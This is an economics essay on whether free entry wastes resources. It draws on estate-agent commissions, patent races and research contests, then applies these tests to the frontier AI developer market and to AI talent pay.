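American estate agents have long worked under conditions close to the cartel example. They typically charged about 6 percent of a house's price, regardless of the price or the number of agents. When house prices rise, agents earn more per sale, though each sale probably takes no more work. Autor pointed out in the lecture notes *Applied Competitive Analysis* that the higher commission is not itself wasteful, because the agent gains what the seller loses. It causes waste when it attracts people from other jobs. No more houses are sold and sellers pay no less, so the new agents' earnings come out of the existing agents' earnings, and whatever the new agents would have produced in their old jobs is lost.

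Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, looked for this in census data on 282 metropolitan areas in 1980 and 1990. Where land prices rose, more people became estate agents, each sold fewer houses per hour worked, and their real wages stayed the same. Hsieh (2005), in *The Tragedy of the Commission*, a submission to the US Department of Justice, illustrated the result with two cities:

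| | Boston, 1980 | Minneapolis, 1980 | Boston, 1990 | Minneapolis, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a house | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Houses sold per agent | 6 | 7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

At a 6 percent commission, the 1990 figures come to $39,600 per agent in both Boston and Minneapolis, although sellers in Boston paid twice as much per house. Hsieh estimated the waste across the country at $8.2 billion in 1990, about half of what agents earned, using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark. A different benchmark city would change the figure. Agents spent some of their time looking for clients by cold calling, handing out notepads with their picture on them, and giving away pumpkins. They spent a larger share of their time on this in cities with more agents.

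Agents in expensive cities might instead have sold fewer houses because they gave each client better service. Hsieh and Moretti couldn't completely rule this out. But they found that in cities where prices had risen, buyers searched only slightly longer and houses sold faster, so it is hard to see what extra work the agents would have been doing.

*The Costs of Free Entry* (Barwick and Pathak, 2011) tested the same idea more directly by following 10,088 individual agents and 257,923 listings in the towns around Boston from 1998 to 2007. When the number of agents rose, houses were no more likely to sell and sold no faster, while experienced agents lost market share. Listings by inexperienced agents were 9 percent less likely to sell than those of agents with at least six years' experience, so some newcomers probably made the service worse.

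Barwick and Pathak estimated that agents gave up other income worth about 80 percent of their revenue. Not all of that was waste, since some agents are needed to sell houses. Their simulation of a lower commission better indicates how much was avoidable. Halving the rate would have reduced entry by a third and increased the number of houses sold per agent by 73 percent. Having fewer agents would have saved $900 million, compared with $4.1 billion paid in commissions over the ten years. Sellers would have saved another $2 billion, but that is a transfer from agents.

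More recent data support the same conclusion. Barwick and Wong (2019), in *Competition in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, reported that membership of the national association of estate agents grew from 760,000 in 2000 to 1,359,000 in 2018, while home sales stayed at about 6 million a year, so sales per member fell from 7.9 to 4.4. The average commission rate paid to buyers' agents in Boston fell only slightly, from 2.45 percent to 2.31 percent. One reason is that buyers' agents could steer clients away from houses that offered agents a low commission. Such houses were 5 percent less likely to sell and took twenty days longer to sell.

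Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu (2022), in *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices*, found that entry had not removed all of the extra earnings from working in an expensive city. Between 1996 and 2021, agents earned about 3 percent more where homes cost 10 percent more. At a fixed commission rate, they would have earned 10 percent more if they had sold as many houses as agents in cheaper places. Other workers earned about 2 percent more in those expensive places, so little of the agents' advantage was specific to their trade.

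There is good evidence that excess entry happens and can waste a large part of an industry's revenue. But radio and estate agency are unusual, because a new firm does little or nothing to lower the price that listeners or house sellers pay. In the Cournot example, lower prices offset more than a third of the cost of the additional firms, so industries where firms undercut each other should waste less than these two did.

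### What an assessor has to measure

To judge whether a particular firm's entry is worthwhile, start with the profit it expects to make. Subtract what its rivals lose on the sales it takes from them, then add the benefits to others that it isn't paid for and subtract any harm it causes them. Savings from lower prices on purchases that customers would have made anyway should be left out, since the sellers lose the same amount. This requires estimates of the following:

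- The share of the newcomer's sales that rivals would otherwise have made. For an AI developer, this depends on how readily customers switch between models.
- What rivals would have earned on each lost sale, after the cost of supplying it. If they were selling at cost, the lost sales don't matter.
- The newcomer's set-up costs, valued at what the people and equipment could have produced elsewhere.
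- How much customers gain from the new product beyond what they pay, compared with the best product they could already buy.
- Any sales that rivals gain because the newcomer has made the whole market larger.
- Benefits and harms to people who are neither customers nor competitors.

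## Value what one more research team adds

When two teams discover the same drug, the second discovery adds little because the world already has the drug. The sales a newcomer takes from its rivals therefore don't measure the value of its research. An additional team may make the discovery sooner, or succeed where the others would have failed by trying a method they neglected, but it may also just repeat their work.

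### Patent races

Suppose a team's success rate on a problem is a constant 0.1 a year, so its chance of solving the problem in any given month doesn't depend on how long it has been trying. One team then takes 10 years on average. If several teams work independently, their rates add, so the first success comes after an average of 5 years with two teams and 2 years with five. A sixth team shortens the average wait by four months, from 24 months to 20, though it may cost as much to run as the second team, which saved five years.

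Economists call this a patent race, because the first team to succeed gets the patent and the others get nothing. The table adds invented values, in millions of dollars. The discovery is worth 100 on the day somebody makes it, both to the winner and to society. Each team costs 10 to set up, and interest is 5 percent a year, so an earlier discovery is worth more today.

| Teams | Average wait in years | Value today of the discovery | Added by the last team | Expected prize of each team | Surplus after set-up costs |
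|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 80.0 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 5.7 | 28.6 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 90.9 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 40.9 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 92.3 | 1.4 | 15.4 | 32.3 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 94.7 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 95.2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | −4.8 |

Two teams would be best, but nine enter. The sixth team expects to receive 15.4, of which only 1.4 comes from making the discovery sooner and 14 is taken from the other five teams' expected winnings.

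In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), firms also choose how much to invest, and investing more raises their rate of success. Loury found that too many firms enter, and that each invests more than is best for the group because it ignores its rivals' losses. If small teams are as efficient as large ones, there is no limit to the number that enter. These results assume that the prize equals the discovery's value to society.

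In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition in research increases innovation, but competition in selling existing products reduces it compared with monopoly. Competition in research may also push innovation past the best level for society, with research that is too fast and takes too few risks. They also found that a monopolist can profit by getting ahead of potential rivals to keep its monopoly. In that case, the threat of entry speeds up research even though no one enters.

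### Does each rival make the others try harder?

In a patent race, extra effort at least makes the discovery happen sooner. The Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, omits this benefit. Each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as in a raffle where the prize stays the same however many tickets people buy.

If a contestant spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it can expect to gain Vx/(x + Y) − x from a prize of V. Spending another dollar pays as long as VY/(x + Y)² is greater than 1. With n equal contestants, Y is (n − 1)x, and each ends up spending (n − 1)V/n². Together they spend (n − 1)V/n. For a prize of 100, this gives:

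| Contestants | Spent by each | Spent by all | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

A contestant with no rivals would win with a token effort, so the first rival makes a big difference. After that, each newcomer makes the others try less hard, even though total effort keeps rising. It is therefore not a general law that more rivals make everyone try harder. (This doesn't settle whether AI developers take more risks as rivals join, since in that contest one developer's haste can endanger the rest.)

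With free entry, contestants again spend as much as the prize is worth. If entry costs 4, five contestants enter, and together they spend 20 on entry and 80 on competing. Whether that money is wasted depends on what their effort produces.

The Tullock contest assumes a particular distribution of luck, and other distributions give different answers. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) studies contests among equally able people in which performance is effort plus luck and the best performer wins a fixed prize. A little more effort changes the result only if a contestant would otherwise have tied with the best-performing rival. In a larger field, that rival is likely to have been luckier, so the incentive to work depends on how often contestants have that much luck. If every amount of luck within some range is equally likely, the number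 of rivals doesn't affect how hard each contestant works.

If luck is occasionally enormous, total effort can fall as contestants are added, because the winner tends to be far ahead and a bit more work rarely changes the result. In one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples, total effort with k contestants is 2/(k + 1), so going from two contestants to five halves it. They cite evidence that the value of inventions is distributed this way, with a few worth vastly more than the rest. But they found almost no research on how the type of luck affects behavior in real contests. The one laboratory study they knew of used only milder kinds of luck, and total effort in it rose with the number of contestants.

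### The case for inviting only two

Sponsors of research contests can choose how many teams to admit. In 1991 the US Air Force picked its new fighter in a fly-off, and Lockheed won a production contract then estimated at more than $90 billion (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999, *Acquisition Reform*).

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argued that the sponsor of a research contest should restrict entry because each firm does less research when it has more rivals. In Taylor's model, firms pay for one attempt at a time, and each attempt gives a result of random quality. Firms keep trying until they have a result that is good enough, and the firm with the best result at the deadline wins.

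Fullerton and McAfee (1996) showed in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* that, under a condition on contestants' costs, a sponsor pays least for a given amount of research when there are two contestants. The Tullock formula helps explain why. To get 50 worth of effort, a sponsor needs a prize of 100 with two contestants but only 62.5 with five. Each of the two expects a profit of 25, however, and would pay up to that much to enter, so the sponsor's net cost after entry fees is 50 in either case. If contestants also have set-up costs, they will pay that much less to enter. The sponsor therefore bears those costs, which are lower in total for two contestants than for five.

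Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, found that Taylor's reason for limiting entry rests partly on a mistake, a term missing from the derivation. When attempts are cheap and limited in number, adding a rival can make firms hold out for a better result, because they still expect a profit and will search harder to defend it. As more rivals enter, that profit shrinks and firms eventually accept weaker results, as Taylor had said.

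With no limit on attempts, Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that two contestants are best, but the advantage can be tiny. Suppose the prize is 100 and each attempt costs 1. Two teams would each keep trying until they got a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 attempts on average. Ten teams would each stop at a result in the top 10 percent, which takes about 10. Either way, the teams make about 100 attempts in total, which cost as much as the prize. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the winning result averages 99.3 with two teams and 99.1 with ten. Set-up costs, which this model leaves out, would strengthen the case for two. A limit on attempts can weaken it, and more than two contestants may then be best if a few results are far better than the rest.

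Fullerton, Linster and colleagues tested Taylor's model with 103 students at the University of New Mexico, who paid to draw random numbers and could win a prize for drawing the highest number in their group. Most stopped once they had a good enough number. They usually drew slightly less often than the model predicted, except in the contest with many players and a long deadline. In that contest, the most persistent players had time to more than make up for those who gave up early, and the groups sometimes spent too much.

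### What happened when more programmers joined

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) has much better data on the other side of the argument. TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions, divided entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. Room sizes varied, partly because some people who signed up didn't appear. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem, allowing for differences in skill. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where each contest is one room's attempt at one problem.

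Each additional competitor lowered the average score in the room by 4.63 points, from a typical average of 283. That fits the theory that people try less hard against more rivals. But a sponsor cares about the best solution, and each additional competitor lowered the top score by only 0.88 points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. More competitors meant more chances of an exceptional answer, which roughly made up for the loss of effort.

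The effect of an additional competitor also depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single standard category, such as geometry, for which programmers knew the usual approach. An additional competitor lowered the top score on these problems by 5.46 points. The top score rose by about 2.19 points on problems that combined several categories, where it was less clear which approach would work. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the 2.19-point gain was small and imprecisely estimated.

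It is also a gain for the sponsor, who doesn't pay the losers for their time. A typical room had 18 or 19 people, so one more added about 5 percent to the work done. The top score averaged about 314 over all problems, so a gain of 2.19 is less than 1 percent. That could be worthwhile if a slightly better program is very valuable, but it doesn't show that the extra programmer's time was well spent. Since 99 percent of the contests had between 15 and 20 people, the study provides little evidence about whether an industry should have two firms or five.

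Average effects also hide differences between contestants. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 programmers in 755 contests and found that most did worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* suggests that the most skilled do better because they can expect to need a better performance to win against a larger field. If firms in an industry respond as these programmers did, a newcomer could make the leaders work harder and discourage everyone else.

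### Trying something different

More teams help on uncertain problems because they don't all try the same thing. Suppose a problem has many possible methods, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. A second team with its own method raises the chance of success from 20 to 36 percent, and a fifth raises it from 59 to 67 percent. The second team adds nothing if it uses the first team's method and that method is bound to fail.

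Competition for a prize can push teams toward the same method. Suppose two teams each choose between method A, which has a 50 percent chance of working, and method B, which has a 20 percent chance. If both teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first. If both choose A, each has a 25 percent chance of winning. A team that switched to B would have only a 15 percent chance, so neither will switch. The second team therefore adds nothing to the 50 percent chance that somebody succeeds, although it would raise that chance to 60 percent by using B.

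A single firm can also run several teams, and it has good reason to give them different methods, so fewer firms need not mean fewer attempts. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz describe a market where the number of projects doesn't depend on the number of firms. In this market, two firms with the same discovery would compete until neither made a profit. A project therefore makes a profit only if all the others fail, whoever owns them. They also found that such a market does less research than would be best for society. Even a repeated discovery has some value in this case, since customers pay less when two firms have it.

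### When too few teams enter

Research can have unpaid benefits for others, which economists call spillovers. In the patent race, the sixth team adds 1.4 and costs 10, so society loses 8.6. But if the team published its failed experiments, and this saved each of the other five teams 2 in wasted work, society would gain 1.4 instead. The team would earn nothing for this help and would be less likely to win, so it may prefer to keep its failures secret.

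Copying discourages entry in the same way as a smaller prize, and it can push the number of teams below the best level. When the winner keeps the discovery's full value, nine teams enter, which is far too many. If imitation leaves the winner with 30 percent of that value, two teams enter, which is the best number. At 20 percent only one enters, and at 10 percent nobody does, although the first team would have left society 56.7 better off. How easily AI developers can copy one another therefore matters as much as how many of them there are.

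## Apply the tests to the frontier AI market

The number of AI developers depends on how good a model must be for its maker to count as a contender. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for work such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. But only 8 developers had reached what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier, where no model of the same quality costs less, up from 2 three years earlier.

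A mediocre model can therefore qualify by being cheap, and an outstanding one can miss out because an equally good model costs slightly less. The figure of 8 is a rough guide to how many companies offer the best deal at some level of quality, not how many are closest to the best current capability.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the developers whose models had appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The total rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Of those 85, 75 made open models, which anyone can download and run. The other 10 made closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, and that number hadn't changed since April. Some developers of open models merely adapt models that others trained.

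| Who counts as a contender | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose model has appeared on OpenRouter | 85 | December 2025 |
| Developers of language models in the OECD's data | 47 | April 2026 |
| Developers with a model better than the original GPT-4 | 16 | November 2024 |
| Developers of closed models on OpenRouter | 10 | December 2025 |
| Developers on the OECD's frontier of price and quality | 8 | April 2026 |

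The figure of 16 comes from *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), which used a ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. A little over a year earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, OpenAI's best model had an expected win rate of only 58 percent against the fourth-ranked developer's best model, compared with about 71 percent against the original GPT-4. A fairly small change in what counts as "near" the best can therefore add a dozen developers.

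New companies can reach the top quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-ranked models. But other start-ups have been taken over, and Korinek and Vipra thought rising costs played an important part in the takeovers of Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. The OpenRouter totals can't show such exits, because they include every developer that ever offered a model there.

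The number of developers that matters for wasted money is probably closer to ten than fifty. Dozens of companies that adapt open models may crowd their market, but they don't each pay for a new frontier model.

### Why coming first might pay

Korinek and Vipra compared AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to end up with the monopoly. If AI developers are doing the same, they are competing for a rank-based prize, even though several have paying customers.

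One reason to expect such a prize is that training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If that cost rises faster than the market grows, the market can support fewer developers. In the earlier Cournot example, where seven firms entered and three would have been best, raising the set-up cost from 1 to 4 reduces the number that enter to three and the best number to two. But the loss falls only from 2.5 to 2.4, because the one unnecessary firm now wastes about as much as four did before. So if only three AI developers survived, that wouldn't prove that the waste had ended. If the number of customers also quadrupled, seven firms would enter again, and the loss would be four times as large as at first. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

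Popular models also generate data that their developers can use to improve them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes an economic model in which this feedback pushes the industry toward monopoly once it is strong enough relative to how fast data lose their value. The OECD also warns of this feedback effect, citing work by the economists Hagiu and Wright among others. Korinek and Vipra were more cautious, noting that user data were not the main source of improvement. They also cited Joshua Gans, who had shown how a lagging firm can benefit from data more than the leader if additional data soon stop helping. Unlike users of a social network, chatbot customers gain little directly when other people use the same product.

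Perhaps the strongest reason is that AI now helps with AI research. A developer with better internal models than its rivals can make the next one sooner, which may extend its lead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt this would last, because each improvement tends to be harder than the one before and hardware and electricity will limit progress. They argue that a durable advantage requires exponential growth, which seems too strong. A developer that always stayed six months ahead could earn a great deal even if its lead never grew, as long as customers would pay well for the best model.

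Investors have acted as if they expect large rewards. Generative AI sales were only about $3 billion in 2023, yet by October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Korinek and Vipra inferred from the number of entrants that companies expected very large rewards later. That explains why so many entered, but it doesn't show that the market is winner-take-all, because entrants can also expect large profits from a growing market that several developers share.

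### Leads that last a few months

So far, nobody has kept the lead for long. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each had the best benchmark scores for roughly a year, but from April 2024 the lead changed hands more often. Customers followed quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 percent of its use, and none of them had existed in February.

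Developers stay popular longer than their individual models do. Google and Anthropic together had more than half of OpenRouter's use until September 2025, though they repeatedly traded places, and xAI then led for a time. The largest developer at any moment had between 25 and 50 percent. The market looks more like a series of short contests among the same few companies than one race with a permanent winner. Winning a contest is worth less than a lasting monopoly would be, and a developer has to pay for a new model each time it competes.

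Rivals also copy one another. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

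According to the patent-race calculation, imitation on that scale should discourage entry and could even leave too few developers. It also makes the losers' work more valuable to everyone else, since a company can publish a useful method without having the best model. Google researchers published the transformer, the design today's language models rely on, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for GPT-4's level of quality fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years. These declines don't by themselves show that competition is reducing the prize, because a seller can keep the same margin if its costs fall as fast as its prices.

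Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing model. In a given week, only 1.8 percent of closed models on OpenRouter changed price, compared with 5.5 percent of open ones. New closed models tended to cost the same as the old ones but were more capable. The average price customers paid per token, the small piece of text developers charge for, therefore stayed fairly steady in 2025 even as quality rose. The OECD adds that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so the cost of a task may rise even as the price of a token falls.

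### Whose customers does a new model take?

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes every day, so researchers can see how use of rival models changes when a new one appears. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined three releases from early 2025. The later study by Demirer and colleagues covered six, comparing each new model with the five most popular ones for 20 days before and after its release.

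| New model | Developer | What happened to other popular models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | No clear loss, and total use grew with the new model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nearly as much as the new model gained, with little effect on rivals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Growth in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model leveled off, without a sudden change |
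| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Little or no visible loss |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | Rivals continued on their earlier trends, and total use jumped |

When Anthropic's new model replaces its old one, no rival loses a sale, so this isn't business stealing. Something similar happened on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The share of business customers using the two most popular existing models dropped steeply, but OpenAI's were the only widely used models that Azure offered. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the results, concluded that new models rarely draw their users from other developers.

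That conclusion is too confident because the whole market was growing so fast. Fradkin reported that daily use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025. At that pace, a model with a constant market share would have grown by about 43 percent in 20 days. A model whose use stayed level would have ended up 30 percent below that, so it could have lost a lot of business to a newcomer without any visible drop. This may have happened to Claude and DeepSeek, whose use leveled off after Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. The Grok result is harder to explain this way because Grok's leading rivals kept growing as before.

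But Grok Code Fast 1 was free in a popular coding program, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was free too. People may use a free model for work they would never pay for, so volume can greatly overstate the value of the new use. OpenRouter covers only part of the market. A programmer who switched from buying directly from OpenAI to using Grok through OpenRouter would look like a new user, even though OpenAI had lost a customer. Millions of people use chatbots through the developers' own apps, which the data exclude.

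Company spending records offer a partial check. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, can see which of its business customers pay for AI. Its *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rose from 16.7 to 30.6 percent in one quarter, while OpenAI's slipped from 36.8 to 35.2 percent. If all of Anthropic's additional customers had left OpenAI, OpenAI would have lost nearly 14 percentage points instead of 1.6. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that by July Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI, and that 52 percent of the businesses that used either company used both.

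Those businesses may still have cut their spending with OpenAI when they added Anthropic, and the customer counts wouldn't show it. Azure's records through June 2025 suggest that many firms concentrate their spending. The share of firms using more than one model in a month had doubled in two years to about half, but most of these firms still put over 90 percent of their use into a single model.

All of these studies follow existing developers, but Mankiw and Whinston's theorem is about the entry of a new one. Of the six releases on OpenRouter, only Grok came from a recent entrant. The evidence suggests that a new model can bring in new use, but it doesn't show what share of its sales a new developer takes from rivals.

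### What customers gain from having a choice

The variety effect depends on models differing, and they clearly do. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's models led in just over half of the 12 types of use they tracked, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Much of the demand was for models well below the best. Even the model at the 90th percentile of use scored about 0.6 on an index of ability, while the best available scored over 0.7. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score, yet their share of use reached 45 percent only briefly and was back at 25 percent by December 2025.

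The market is much closer to winner-take-all within a single type of use than it is overall. Economists measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. For translation, the figure was close to 8,000, the same as if there were only two developers, with shares of about 89 and 11 percent. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The market as a whole was less concentrated because different developers led in different uses. A newcomer can therefore win customers without beating everyone at everything, which is one reason to expect less waste than in a contest with a single prize.

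The value of this choice is harder to judge. MIT FutureTech was surprised that older models kept many users even though OpenRouter made it easy to switch. Some customers may prefer the old model's style, in which case having more models benefits them. Others may have built their software around it and find it expensive to switch. The developer could then charge them more, and their staying would not show that they value variety. The share of the market that "good enough" AI will eventually capture is very uncertain, according to CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank. If most customers come to regard such models as interchangeable, another developer will add little variety.

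Business stealing does the most harm when sellers earn a lot on each sale. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of serving their customers. If those observers were right and nothing else mattered, taking a rival's sale would have done society no harm. But no developer could have recovered its research costs at those prices, so developers would have had to enter for the sake of later profits. That would make the market more like a rank-based contest.

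The prices in Demirer and colleagues' data suggest margins may be larger than that. Many companies can host the same open model, and they compete on price, so its price should be fairly close to the cost of running it. A closed model with the same ability score cost eight to ten times as much. Some of that difference probably reflects higher running costs or better quality that the score misses, but some is very likely profit on each sale.

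Lower prices also may not bring in many more customers. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with about 11 percent more use. Much of that increase presumably shifted from other hosts, so a price cut across the whole market should raise use by less, at least in the short run. Most of what customers save when entry lowers prices would then be a transfer from sellers.

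### The money at stake

The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Customers pay far less than that for AI. In an investment podcast interview (Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*), the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026.

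A direct comparison exaggerates the gap, because buildings and chips last for years. If all $660 billion went to AI and lost its value evenly over five years, the annual cost would be $132 billion. More importantly, most of this spending doesn't depend on the number of developers. A data center that runs models for customers is needed whether one company or ten train the models. Excess entry wastes money mainly on research and training, which each developer has to do for itself.

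The final training run may be a small part of that. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A developer must also pay for researchers, data and earlier experiments, which may well cost more than the final run. But it would take about 470 duplicate runs at that price to account for even a tenth of $660 billion.

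Developers' losses don't show whether there are too many developers. A company may lose money because others are repeating its research, which is wasteful, or because competition forces it to lower its prices, which benefits customers. Investors lose money either way, so a fall in AI companies' share prices is ambiguous too.

### Which conditions hold

| Condition that leads to excess entry | Does it hold for frontier AI? | Main reason |
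|---|---|---|
| Companies enter as long as they expect a profit | Partly | xAI caught up within 17 months, but some developers have other motives |
| Each entrant pays a large set-up cost | Yes | Each must pay for its own research and training |
| Existing developers sell less after entry | Unmeasured | Fast growth may be hiding their losses |
| The price is above the cost of one more sale | Probably, for closed models | They cost far more than open models with similar scores |
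| Products are much alike | No | Different models lead in different uses |
| A small lead brings most of the reward | Only within some uses | Many customers choose a cheaper or older model |
| The winner's lead lasts | Not so far | Rivals have caught up within months |
| The losers' work is worthless | No | Others copy it, and anyone can download open models |

Meta is the clearest example of a company with a motive other than profiting from AI itself. It gave away its Llama models, which did no harm to its main business of selling advertising. Companies usually stop entering a market when they no longer expect to profit from it, but a company like Meta may stay even if its AI never makes a profit.

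An invented example shows how much depends on the unmeasured line in the table. Suppose a new developer sells $10 billion of services a year, spends $5 billion serving customers and $4 billion on research and training, and makes a profit of $1 billion. Its rivals also keep 50 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. If a fifth of the newcomer's sales are taken from rivals, the rivals lose $1 billion and society breaks even before counting what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If the share is four-fifths, the rivals lose $4 billion, and customers would have to gain $3 billion, or 30 cents for every dollar they spend with the newcomer, for society to break even.

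Taken at face value, the studies of new releases suggest that frontier AI is close to the first case, but it could be closer to the second after allowing for the growth that rivals might otherwise have had. Either way, the argument that money is being wasted is weaker than it was for estate agents, whose numbers grew while the service stayed the same and commissions hardly fell. The argument would become much stronger if AI research tools let one developer keep its lead, because the others would then have spent billions on a contest with a single lasting winner.

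Demirer and colleagues point out that the ideal way to measure substitution would be to randomly give some users access to a model and withhold it from others. A developer could run that experiment on its own customers, but it would need its rivals' sales records to see which rivals the customers without access switched to.

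## Judge whether frontier AI draws too much talent

A developer's accounts show what it pays a researcher, but not what the researcher's work would have been worth to society in another job. Suppose a university pays someone $300,000 a year for work worth $600,000 to society, and an AI developer offers $3 million. The offer roughly reflects what the developer expects to gain. Part of that gain is new value, such as a better model, and part is profit taken from rivals. The social value of the researcher's work at the developer is the gain minus the profit taken from rivals, plus any benefits to others that the developer isn't paid for. The move is good for society if that total is more than $600,000.

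Without such benefits, society loses only if more than 80 percent of the $3 million comes from rivals. Very high pay is therefore weak evidence that AI draws too much talent.

### Why able people crowd together

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, explained why the most able people tend to choose the same occupation. A great singer has few good alternatives to singing, but someone with general ability could be among the best in several fields, and picks the one where being slightly better pays most. Pay is higher in large markets and in fields such as recorded music, where one person can serve a huge audience. Murphy and colleagues added that young industries attract talent because it is easy to start a firm in them and to see who contributed what, which describes AI fairly well.

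In their model of two industries, the best entrepreneur in each industry sets the rate at which its methods improve. Suppose the best entrepreneur overall can improve an industry by 10 percent a year, the second best by 9 percent and the hundredth best by 3 percent. If the top 99 all choose the industry where firms can grow largest, it improves by 10 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. Moving the second-best person would raise the other industry's rate to 9 percent without slowing the first. That person stays because the second-best entrepreneur in the larger market still earns more than the best in the smaller one.

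Real industries don't depend on one person. Murphy and colleagues argued that crowding would usually be inefficient even without that dependence, but less so if people have talents specific to one field or work better near others of similar ability. Both are probably true of AI researchers to some extent. The model also assumes that progress in one industry doesn't help the other, but biologists and engineers can use AI tools.

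Murphy and colleagues then considered people whose income comes mainly from redistributing wealth. They used the share of students in law as a rough measure of talent going into such work and the share in engineering as a measure of talent going into innovation, and compared both with economic growth from 1970 to 1985. The table shows the difference in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with 10 more students in every 100 choosing each subject.

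| Subject | What the estimate allows for | 91 countries | 55 countries with at least 10,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Income in 1960 | +0.54 | +1.25 |
| Engineering | Also investment, schooling, government spending and coups | −0.10 | +0.54 |
| Law | Income in 1960 | −0.31 | −0.65 |
| Law | Also investment, schooling, government spending and coups | −0.24 | −0.78 |

Only the +1.25 is clearly different from zero. The first +0.54 and the −0.78 are borderline, and the other five could easily be due to chance. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and educated more children, so engineers may have had little to do with their growth. Murphy and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that lawyers do different work in different countries. The evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that lawyers are bad for growth.

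The regressions are even less informative about AI, because most AI researchers would count as engineers, the supposedly good group, even if much of their pay came at rivals' expense.

### Pay and rumors of pay

Most published figures for top AI pay are offers that somebody described to a reporter. In July 2025, Meta was reportedly offering star researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, compared the companies' statements. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real, and cheap compared with the value companies create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation.

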